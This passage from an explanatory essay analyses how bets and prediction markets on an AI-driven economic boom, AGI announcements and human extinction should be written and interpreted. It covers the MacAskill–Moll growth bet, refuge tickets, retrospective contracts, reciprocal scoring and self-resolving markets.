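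If traders did respond to the releases, good news about closed models probably didn't mainly make bond buyers fear extinction more or expect a boom they would share, because either would have raised yields. We can't tell from the yields whether those buyers expected a weaker economy, or a stronger one that would leave them behind or make the rich save more. Knowing who bought the bonds would help. Heavy buying by people who depend on wages would support Maresca's explanation, and buying by newly rich shareholders would support Caballero's. Andrews and Farboodi found nothing unusual in how many government bonds changed hands, but those totals don't identify the buyers.

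## How should a bet on an AI-driven boom be written and read?

Bond yields depend on many expectations, so nobody can read traders' view of an AI-driven boom directly from them. People who disagree about a boom can instead bet on it and define exactly what would count as one. Five people did this on X in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records their terms.

The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the country's inflation-adjusted output per person, grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. They made three separate bets:

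| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The document gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, because someone who risks one dollar to win four breaks even if they win one time in five.

### What each clause protects against

Output can grow quickly just because a recession has ended. Suppose GDP per head fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 98 within a year. That is 15% growth, but people would still be poorer than before the recession. The bet therefore compares each quarter with the highest GDP per head in any quarter at least a year earlier.

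This previous-peak rule makes the bet a better test of an AI boom, but it also widens the gap between the odds and the probability. After a recovery, a dollar would be worth about as much to people as it was before the recession. Because the rule excludes recoveries, the fast-growth side can win only when the country is richer than ever and most people need the money less.

The fast-growth side could also lose during a boom. Growth of 12% a year for seven years would more than double GDP per head without meeting the 15% condition.

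Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. Energy use could settle the bet if official statistics missed the value of new AI products. But energy use could also jump because of new data centres while most people's incomes stayed flat.

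MacAskill asked for a clause that counts only humans in the population. Suppose output doubled and government statisticians added one AI system to the population count for every person. Official GDP per head would be unchanged, so without the clause MacAskill would lose even though output per human had doubled.

All payments rise and fall with US consumer prices. If prices doubled before MacAskill won, Moll would owe $80,000 instead of $40,000, and that $80,000 would buy what $40,000 bought in August 2026. The growth condition uses a price index that covers everything the country produces, including machines, but consumer prices are a better guide to what the winners could buy. The adjustment doesn't account for how much the winners would need the money.

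Settling the bet immediately helps with that second problem. Fast growth in the second quarter of 2030 would settle the bet that year, when consumption might be only 15% higher. If the winners had to wait through two more years of 15% growth, their consumption would be 52% higher by the time they collected. With γ at 2, the chance of fast growth needed for the bet to break even would rise from about 25% to 37%.

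Early payment also improves MacAskill's odds slightly. If he won in mid-2030, he could invest the $40,000 at 5% after inflation and have about $47,000 by early 2034, when he would have to pay if he lost. Leaving aside any change in the value of money, he would break even at a 17% chance of fast growth instead of 20%.

Nobody has to deposit their stake. If Ho had to lock up $200,000 without interest from August 2026 until early 2034, he would give up about $88,000 in investment returns at 5% a year. He can win at most $50,000, so he would lose money even if he were certain to win.

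The drawback is that the winners rely on the losers' honour and reputation. If the fast-growth side thought there was a 20% chance that the losers wouldn't pay after a boom, but expected to pay their own debts, their break-even chance would rise from 25% to 29%. If Ho couldn't pay, neither Albanie nor Cohen would collect.

If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk. MacAskill's k therefore depends on how much good that donation would do compared with the $10,000 in cash he would pay if he lost. If he would otherwise donate the $10,000 and thinks each dollar would do twice as much good in a boom, he breaks even at an 11% chance of fast growth. If he thinks the boom would come too late for the charity to help much, so each dollar would do a tenth as much good, he breaks even at 71%.

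The remaining clauses deal with disputes. If reported growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the official statisticians' third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the statistics become ambiguous or stop appearing, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome.

### Is the implied probability really 20%?

At 4:1, the fast-growth side breaks even when

odds of fast growth = 1 ÷ (4 × k)

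where k again compares the value of a dollar with and without the event. With γ at 2, the break-even chance depends on the bettor's own consumption:

| Consumption if fast growth happens, compared with if it doesn't | k | Break-even chance of fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 1.78 | 12% |
| The same | 1 | 20% |
| 15% higher | 0.76 | 25% |
| Twice as high | 0.25 | 50% |
| Five times as high | 0.04 | 86% |

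Consumption needn't rise as fast as GDP. If companies put most of the extra output into data centres, people might have little more to spend at first, and k could stay close to 1. Someone who expected to lose their job in the boom might sensibly bet on fast growth even if they thought it had only a 15% chance of happening.

Moll and Ho each gain from the bet if the probability of a boom is below his break-even. If Ho expects to be twice as rich in a boom, he should accept the bet at any probability below 50%, because he would pay when he could most easily afford to. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan is ready to bet against Barnett on the same subject and says he hopes to lose.

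MacAskill and Moll could even agree on the probability of fast growth, say 30%. MacAskill would gain if he thought donations would do twice as much good in a boom, and Moll would gain if he expected to be twice as rich. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post that sides with Moll, says the bet reflects "a genuine and important disagreement". That is probably right, but the stakes alone don't prove it.

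Extinction affects the odds too. Suppose a bettor thinks that, out of 100 possible futures, 20 have fast growth, 20 end in extinction without it, and 60 have neither. Nobody pays in the 20 extinct futures, so the fast-growth side wins in 20 of the 80 where the bet is settled, or 25%. That is just enough to break even if the bettor expects consumption to be 15% higher when they win. The effects of extinction and higher consumption almost cancel here, so 20% is about right as this bettor's probability of fast growth.

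The 4:1 odds are also not a market price. Five people agreed on them in two days, and some might have accepted much worse terms.

### What should the loser pay?

Bettors can offset a fall in the value of money by staking an asset that gains value in a boom. Suppose the fast-growth side expects consumption to double, so a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to that side. If both sides staked shares in a fund that would be worth four times as many dollars with the boom as without it, each share would be worth the same to that side either way, and the break-even chance would return to 20%.

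| Stake unit | Its value in a boom, compared with its value otherwise | Value to the bettor, on the same comparison | Break-even chance at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted dollars | The same | 0.25 | 50% |
| A sum that rises with GDP per head, if that doubles | Twice as high | 0.5 | 33% |
| A fund that does well | Three times as high | 0.75 | 25% |
| A fund that does very well | Four times as high | 1 | 20% |
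| A fund that does badly | Half as high | 0.125 | 67% |

Hanson and Fox used a share fund for their bet on emulations. As the last row shows, rising interest rates could reduce share prices even if profits grew. In that case, using the fund would have made the distortion worse.

Linking the stakes to GDP per head is safer, since the growth bet already relies on that statistic. Under log utility, the link would correct the odds exactly for anyone whose consumption rose in line with GDP per head, but with γ at 2 it would correct only part of the error. The link would make the bet riskier for the sceptics. If GDP per head doubled, Ho would owe $400,000 instead of $200,000, and he might struggle to pay if his own income hadn't risen.

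No single unit for stakes suits every bettor. Stakes held in a fund that quadrupled in value during a boom would suit a bettor whose consumption doubled, but for one whose consumption stayed the same, they would lower the break-even probability of a boom from 20% to about 6%.

### Should the bet pay out on an early sign?

The bet could pay out on an event that happens before most of the boom. Suppose a contract pays $1 as soon as GDP per head has grown by 5% in a year, and traders expect to be 5% richer by then. With γ at 2, a price of 20 cents means they put the chance at about 22%. If the contract paid only after consumption had doubled, the same price would mean they put the chance at 50%.

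The price would then be easier to convert into a probability, but it would be the probability of the early sign rather than of the boom. If half of such accelerations led to a boom, a 22% chance of an acceleration would mean an 11% chance of a boom that way. If only one in ten did, it would mean about a 2% chance. The contract provides no information about which rate is right.

Fox suggested betting on milestones such as the funding of research on safe AI, or a discussion in Congress of AI that rapidly improves itself. A wealthy bettor could easily influence some of these, for example by donating the money needed to reach a funding milestone. Fox also recognised that many such bets make sense only if AI changes the world gradually, leaving winners a few years to enjoy the money. A very sudden boom might begin before any of the bets had paid out.

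### What does making a bet conditional achieve?

A *conditional contract* is void unless a stated condition holds, and traders get their money back if it is void. People can use one to answer questions such as "If a company builds AGI by 2030, will there be mass unemployment in 2032?"

Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20% and thinks it would cause mass unemployment half the time. The last column compares the value of a dollar in each state with its value today:

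| State | Chance | Value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AGI with mass unemployment | 10% | 2 |
| AGI without mass unemployment | 10% | 0.5 |
| No AGI | 80% | 1 |

A contract that pays a dollar for mass unemployment, and is void without AGI, is worth this much to the trader:

(0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 80 cents

The value of a dollar without AGI doesn't appear in the calculation, because the trader neither gains nor loses anything if AGI doesn't arrive. If AGI made every dollar worth a tenth as much as in the table, the 2 and the 0.5 would become 0.2 and 0.05, and the price would still be 80 cents. The condition therefore keeps any difference in the value of money between a world with AGI and one without it from affecting the price.

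The price is 80 cents even though the trader thinks the chance of mass unemployment after AGI is 50%. The condition covers AGI both with and without mass unemployment, and a dollar is worth four times as much to the trader with it as without it. The price would be 50 cents only if a dollar were worth the same in both cases.

Conditional contracts therefore work best when the trader would be about equally rich whichever answer proves correct. One example, for traders who live in neither state, is whether the first company to build AGI will have its headquarters in California or Texas. Making the growth bet void unless a company builds AGI wouldn't help much, because a dollar could still be worth much less if AGI came with a boom than if it came with ordinary growth.

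Making a bet conditional also raises the cost of locking up money. Suppose a trader who cares only about average winnings buys a five-year conditional contract when other investments earn 5% a year. If the condition has a 20% chance of being met, there is an 80% chance that the trader gets the stake back without interest. To match the other investments, each dollar staked would have to become $2.38 on average when the condition is met. If the chance of YES given the condition is 50%, no such trader who knows this would buy either side while YES is priced between 21 and 79 cents. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that prediction markets have little reason to solve the problems of long-running and conditional questions when sports betting is so profitable.

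A clause that voids a bet in strange circumstances makes its odds conditional on those circumstances not arising. Hanson and Fox's bet is void if it becomes too hard to say whether an AI is general, whether it comes from a brain emulation, or which devices count as containing computing power. Their odds therefore apply only to futures in which people can still answer these questions. Suppose emulations and other kinds of AI are equally likely to come first, but half of the futures in which other AI comes first are too strange to judge. Hanson, who bet on emulations, would then have a two-thirds chance of winning if the bet isn't void. Using an arbiter, as in the growth bet, avoids this bias if the arbiter can reach a decision.

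### Could asset prices given AGI reveal k?

Conditional contracts on share prices could show how much richer traders expect to be if AGI arrives. Suppose a fund costs $1 today and will be worth $1.50 in 2031 without AGI. With AGI, it is equally likely to be worth $1 or $5. An investor with γ = 2 keeps all their wealth in the fund.

The fund would be worth $3 on average with AGI and $1.50 without it. Putting those two figures into the formula for k gives 1/4. But the actual k, averaged over the two possible fund values with AGI, $1 and $5, is about 1.17, because a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the investor in the $1 case as in the $5 case.

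The contracts' prices would reflect this too. A contract that pays if the fund is at $1, and is void without AGI, would trade at 96 cents, although the chance is 50%. Anyone who knew γ could undo this distortion with the formula

k = average of (fund value)^γ without AGI ÷ average of (fund value)^γ with AGI

using the conditional prices as the probabilities. Those prices give each outcome extra weight in proportion to (fund value)^(−γ), so multiplying by (fund value)^γ cancels it. In the example, the calculation is 1.5² ÷ (0.9615 × 1² + 0.0385 × 5²), or 1.17.

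The result depends heavily on γ, which can't be inferred from the prices. The same prices would give a k of 1.3 if γ were 1, which would mean an ordinary contract on AGI was too expensive, and about 0.6 if γ were 3, which would mean it was too cheap.

The method also assumes that the traders' wealth rises and falls with the fund. A worker with no shares could badly need money while the fund was at $5. A market on the typical household's consumption given AGI would be more relevant to such a worker, but it would hide the differences between households. Neither market could reveal a risk of extinction.

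### Correcting the price of a listed AGI contract

Kalshi has a contract that pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract, showed these prices in June 2026:

| Announcement before | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | 64 cents |
| 1 January 2030 | 71 cents |
| 1 January 2031 | 73 cents |

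The company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, but the rules contain no test of what the AI can do. Describing a system as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. The company can be private, as long as at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its profile or finances.

An announcement that AGI has arrived might mean little. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them gave a definition or a test.

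On a strict reading, neither statement meets the rules. Huang didn't say that Nvidia had built AGI, and Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Bauschard (2026) also concludes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI didn't officially declare it had built AGI. But a slightly more formal statement could have made YES worth a dollar without changing anyone's standard of living.

It also matters whose announcement counts. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* covers a similar Kalshi contract that pays only if OpenAI makes the announcement. In April 2026 it traded at 44 cents for an announcement before 2030, while the contract that counts an announcement by any company traded at 71 cents two months later. News in between may explain some of the gap, but the broader contract should cost more anyway because several other companies could make the claim.

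We can first correct the 73-cent price for the time a trader's money is locked up, which in June 2026 was about four and a half years. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere and Kalshi paid no interest, neither side of the contract would be worth buying to a trader who put the chance between 66% and 91%. With the 3.25% interest that Kalshi paid in February, that range narrows to 71% to 80%.

That range assumes that nobody gets paid until the end. YES pays out as soon as a company makes the announcement, and traders who expected one after two years would have a range of about 69% to 74%. The table below uses the wider range of 71% to 80% and then corrects it for k, with γ at 2:

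| Traders' consumption after an announcement, compared with no announcement | k | Chance of an announcement before 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 1.78 | 57% to 69% |
| The same | 1 | 71% to 80% |
| 15% higher | 0.76 | 76% to 84% |
| Twice as high | 0.25 | 91% to 94% |

The range is 57% to 94%, but the second row is the most plausible for this contract because a company could announce AGI years before most people became much richer or poorer, and the winners would collect immediately. The last row would apply only if announcements came after an enormous boom, or if traders started spending their expected wealth as soon as they heard the news.

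The June price also can't reflect GPT-6 Astra or what Huang and Brockman said about it. If their statements made traders think a formal announcement was more likely, the price would have risen even without a change in expected economic growth.

The price of this contract can therefore be high even when the growth bet is unlikely to win. If there is a 75% chance of an announcement before 2031, and a 25% chance that such an announcement leads to 15% growth by the end of 2033, the chance of both is about 19%.

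## Can extinction forecasts be rewarded without waiting for the outcome?

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, whereas people who win a bet on an AI-driven boom can still collect something. Anyone who wants to reward good extinction forecasts therefore has to pay earlier or judge them by something other than the outcome.

### Points instead of dollars

Manifold's play money, called mana, and a reputation for accuracy on Metaculus don't depend on the value of a dollar, but as with dollars, no one would be alive to benefit from them after extinction.

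Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. A site will score them by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% scores −0.105, 1% scores −0.010, and 0% scores zero. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody gets a score. The forecaster therefore does best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. In practice this incentive is weak, because few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2100 to see their scores.

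By January 2025, 1,285 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and their combined forecast was 1%. In June 2026, a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders, according to a list of markets by its creator, James Dillard. Extinction from any cause should be at least as likely as extinction from AI alone, so the two forecasts can't both be right. A trader who thought 14% was far too high would have little reason to correct it, since buying NO at 86 and waiting until 2100 for a payout of 100 would earn about 0.2% a year.

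Forecasts on the same site can also be hard to reconcile. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated…* compared a 0.3% forecast of extinction on Metaculus with questions about particular disasters. Together, those questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, or 3.66% in a version that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. These numbers don't strictly contradict the 0.3%, because a few hundred million people might survive and recover. But the forecast for a related question, listed on the page for jzima's *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), is a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of such a fall. Multiplying gives a 2.7% or 0.8% chance of extinction, still well above 0.3%, although the forecasts come from different dates.

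The mismatch arises partly because different people answer each question, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* explains. How a site combines the answers also matters. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median of 70 forecasts was 1% and the mean was 13.2%, so the higher half of the forecasts must have averaged roughly 25%.

A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a list of Manifold questions, called many of the questions "mana-weighted polls". In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous trader similarly compares Manifold's extinction markets to opinion polls. A poll can be informative, but these count only the opinions of people who chose to take part, and they give the most weight to those willing to tie up the most mana.

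### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson looked for an asset that people could trade now and that would stay valuable until as close to extinction as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with food and power for several years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period.

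The price of a refuge ticket would rise with the danger, but also with general wealth and the local cost of a room. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore adds a matching resort beside each refuge that is equally basic but offers little protection. He measures the danger by the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

Suppose a month at the resort costs $1,000 and the chance of a disaster that month is 1 in 10,000. The refuge would raise a person's chance of surviving the disaster by 50 percentage points, so a refuge ticket reduces their risk of death by 50 in a million. If buyers will pay $10 to avoid each one-in-a-million risk, the protection is worth $500 to them, and a refuge ticket costs $1,500, or 1.5 times as much as a resort ticket. If the chance of disaster doubles, a refuge ticket costs $2,000, or twice as much as a resort ticket.

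The ratio would also be 1.5 if the disaster were ten times as likely but the refuge improved the chance of survival by only 5 percentage points. The ratio reflects the danger from disasters that the refuge would help people survive. If an AI system could kill everyone inside as easily as everyone outside, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, even if traders thought extinction was nearly certain. Fox adds that holders must have time to reach the refuge and that people must still honour the tickets.

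Hanson suggests building refuges of different strengths, so that the gaps between their ticket prices show how severe a disaster traders expect. He also proposes tickets valid only if a certain policy goes ahead, such as a programme to cool the climate. Suppose a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets if the programme goes ahead and two if it doesn't. This would suggest that traders expect less danger with the programme. It wouldn't prove that the programme would reduce the danger, because governments might be more likely to start it in futures that were safer anyway.

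A commenter on *Refuge Markets* predicted that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answers such worries by arguing that prices remain useful if the refuge has a substantial chance of honouring its tickets. Doubt about this affects a comparison of two policies only if the refuge is more likely to turn people away under one of them. This defends the comparison well, but the doubt would still make the overall danger look smaller. Someone would also have to subsidise the refuges, because ticket sales wouldn't cover their cost.

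### Contracts on smaller disasters and warning signs

Traders can collect on bets about disasters that most people survive, or about the near misses Stuart Armstrong describes, but the prices of those bets don't measure how often such events would lead to extinction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, asked about both smaller catastrophes and extinction. Its participants were experts and *superforecasters*, people with very good records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's summary of the AI forecasts, written with Rose Hadshar, gives these median answers for 2100:

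| | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI causes extinction | Second answer ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The two groups' forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of eight, mostly because their forecasts of a catastrophe differ by a factor of almost six. They differ much less on how likely a catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. A contract on the catastrophe could therefore address most of their disagreement if it could pay out, but a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people might also destroy the exchange.

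A contract on a smaller disaster would be more likely to pay, but would require a longer extrapolation to extinction. Scrooge McDuck suggests basing the extrapolation on how wars, plagues and financial disasters become rarer as they become larger. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents half as common, one that kills eight billion people would happen about once in 1,200 years. If each tenfold increase makes them a tenth as common, it would happen once in 80 million years. Records of small accidents might show which pattern fits so far, but not whether it continues, because an AI system capable of killing everyone might not cause a series of smaller disasters first.

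Other contracts pay out if someone gives a warning. One of Kendiukhov's pays out if Eliezer Yudkowsky says he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Winners would have some time to spend their winnings, but the price would reflect what traders expect Yudkowsky to say. To estimate the risk of extinction from that price, a reader would need to know how often such a warning would be right and whether Yudkowsky would see the danger coming.

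Fox proposes a more general version, in which traders bet on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and know more. This could work for many distant events, but for extinction the later bets would also need a way to pay. If they were ordinary extinction contracts, traders would only be predicting another price that should be zero.

### Asking the survivors

A *retrospective contract* pays according to what people later decide the risk was. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe…* covers the risk that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. In 2100, its creator plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and perhaps superintelligent AI systems what probability people should have given it in 2023. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with only 17 traders.

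Nobody needs to collect after extinction, because the contract pays only if humanity survives. But this also means that traders care only about what experts would say in the futures where people survive. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. In half of them AI is hard to control and kills everyone 90% of the time, and in the other half it is easy to control and kills everyone 2% of the time:

| | Futures | Extinction | Survival | What experts say the risk was |
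|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| AI is easy to control | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 54 | 10% on average |

The risk is 46%, but traders who expect these answers from the experts would price the contract at about 10%. The experts could avoid this error by using only what people knew in 2023, but they would find it hard to ignore that the danger had passed.

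A related Manifold market, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign…*, is designed to correct for survival. In 2100 a panel will describe humanity's chances with a *Beta distribution*, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of survivals and extinctions. Choosing 4 and 1 would put the chance of survival at 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The contract then subtracts one from the first number, because the panel will have seen humanity survive once more than today's traders have. That leaves 3 and 1, or 75%.

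The correction would be much too small if the experts had learned that AI was easy to control. They might choose 98 and 2, which implies a 2% risk of extinction, and subtracting one from the 98 would raise that risk only to 2.02%. The correction treats survival as a single observation, but survivors would also have learned how AI works and how close it came to causing disaster.

The wait is also a problem because, at a 5% annual discount rate, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 3 cents today. Traders in a real-money version would therefore have almost no reason to correct a wrong price.

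### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* pays people within days or weeks by comparing their forecasts with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they come.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to study the evidence and answer honestly. A forecaster who expects this will use their own best estimate of the truth as their best guess at the other team's answer.

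Karger and colleagues show how this could go wrong with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three settle on the same number, none gains by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

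A forecaster also has reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't see, such as an alarming article in an obscure language. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. The organisers can keep the teams anonymous to stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

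In their first test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes, a second for being close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by a lottery that ignored accuracy. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the outcome, and both worked better than no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the outcome.

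This is good evidence that people work harder when they have to match a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence for questions about extinction, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and nobody can offer a panel that incentive for forecasts of extinction.

The second test had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the median forecast for deaths in 2020 without a change in policy was 280,000, while the actual number was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the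 average difference was only about 15%.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say, and the score depended on the second answer. The people who predicted others best gave lower risks themselves:

| Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth on reciprocal scoring |
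|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifths contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the same pattern for extinction from all causes, where the overall medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

If people who predict others well also predict distant events well, these results are a reason to trust the lower numbers. But the score measures how well someone understands superforecasters, so a person who believes extinction is 3% likely can earn an excellent score by correctly predicting that superforecasters will say 0.38%. Hadshar and FRI note that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other.

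*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the distant future. That would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not their own fears were justified. It also found that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

The tournament's early results give little support to either side's view of extinction. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and forecasters' accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching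 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize a mistake that all forecasters share. A commenter on FRI's announcement highlighted a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. But if it did affect them, reciprocal scoring would reward them for predicting the distorted answers.

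### Settling a market on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that settles on a forecast from one of its own traders. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each report a probability once. After every report there is a small chance that the market ends. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, and most traders are paid for moving the market towards it:

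payment = r × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − r) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

In the formula, "old" is the forecast before a trader's report, "new" is the trader's own forecast, and r is the last forecast in the market. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 20% to 30%, and the market pays $100 times the formula's value. The trader earns $8.21 if the last forecast is 40% and loses $2.57 if it is 20%. The last few traders receive a flat fee, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

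The market can end long before any extinction, so traders can collect and spend their winnings. The design's weak point is that traders can influence the forecast that determines their pay. Someone whose evidence suggests a 30% chance of extinction might report 60% to pull later forecasts upwards, because traders earn more when the last forecast is close to their own and near 0% or 100%.

Srinivasan and colleagues show that this temptation to lie disappears if enough people with fresh evidence trade afterwards. Their evidence outweighs one person's lie, so the last forecast can reasonably stand in for the truth. Suppose each trader sees one of two possible clues, and the clue points the right way 80% of the time. By the paper's formula, six later traders are enough to make honesty the best policy, provided everyone else is honest. If traders' evidence is weaker or more finely graded, many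 more later traders can be needed.

The proof relies on five conditions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about each other.
- They would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence.
- Different clues lead to different probabilities, so others can work out a trader's clue from their forecast.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's clue says nothing about another's.
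- Every trader knows something useful, but nobody has overwhelming evidence.

Extinction forecasts fit the second and fourth conditions poorly. The tournament's participants shared their arguments for months and still disagreed, so they probably didn't start from a common view. Many people who worry about AI have also read the same few authors. If a hundred traders base their forecasts on the same essay, the last trader has little more evidence than the first.

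Honest reporting is also not the only stable outcome. Suppose everyone expects later traders to repeat a forecast of 5%. A trader with good evidence for 1% would lose $4.13 by reporting 1% and break even by repeating 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this outcome less plausible because everyone would earn more by sharing what they know. But each trader would have to trust the others to do so.

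*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is more sceptical and calls a market of this kind a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific results would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, and its organisers settled it on the final prices because the experiments took too long. The review does not count this success as evidence for such markets, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments with their design and leave open how it would work if traders disliked risk.

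### How the methods compare

| Method | When it pays | What the price or score reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play money and reputation | When the question closes, if people survive | The opinions of whoever takes part | Nobody gains from correctly predicting extinction |
| Refuge tickets | When the holder sells or uses the ticket | Disasters in which a shelter would help | Leaves out disasters that nobody can hide from |
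| Contracts on smaller disasters and warnings | After the smaller event | The chance of that event | The link to extinction is a guess |
| Retrospective contracts | Decades later, if people survive | What survivors will think the risk was | Survivors mostly come from safer futures |
| Reciprocal scoring | Once the other forecasters have answered | What those forecasters will say | Nobody loses points for a shared mistake |
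| Self-resolving markets | When the market ends at random | What the last trader will say | Traders need independent evidence and a common starting view |

Only reciprocal scoring has had a randomised test, and the test covered events less than a month away. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These answers could show whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting events eight years ahead, though 2100 is much further away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.
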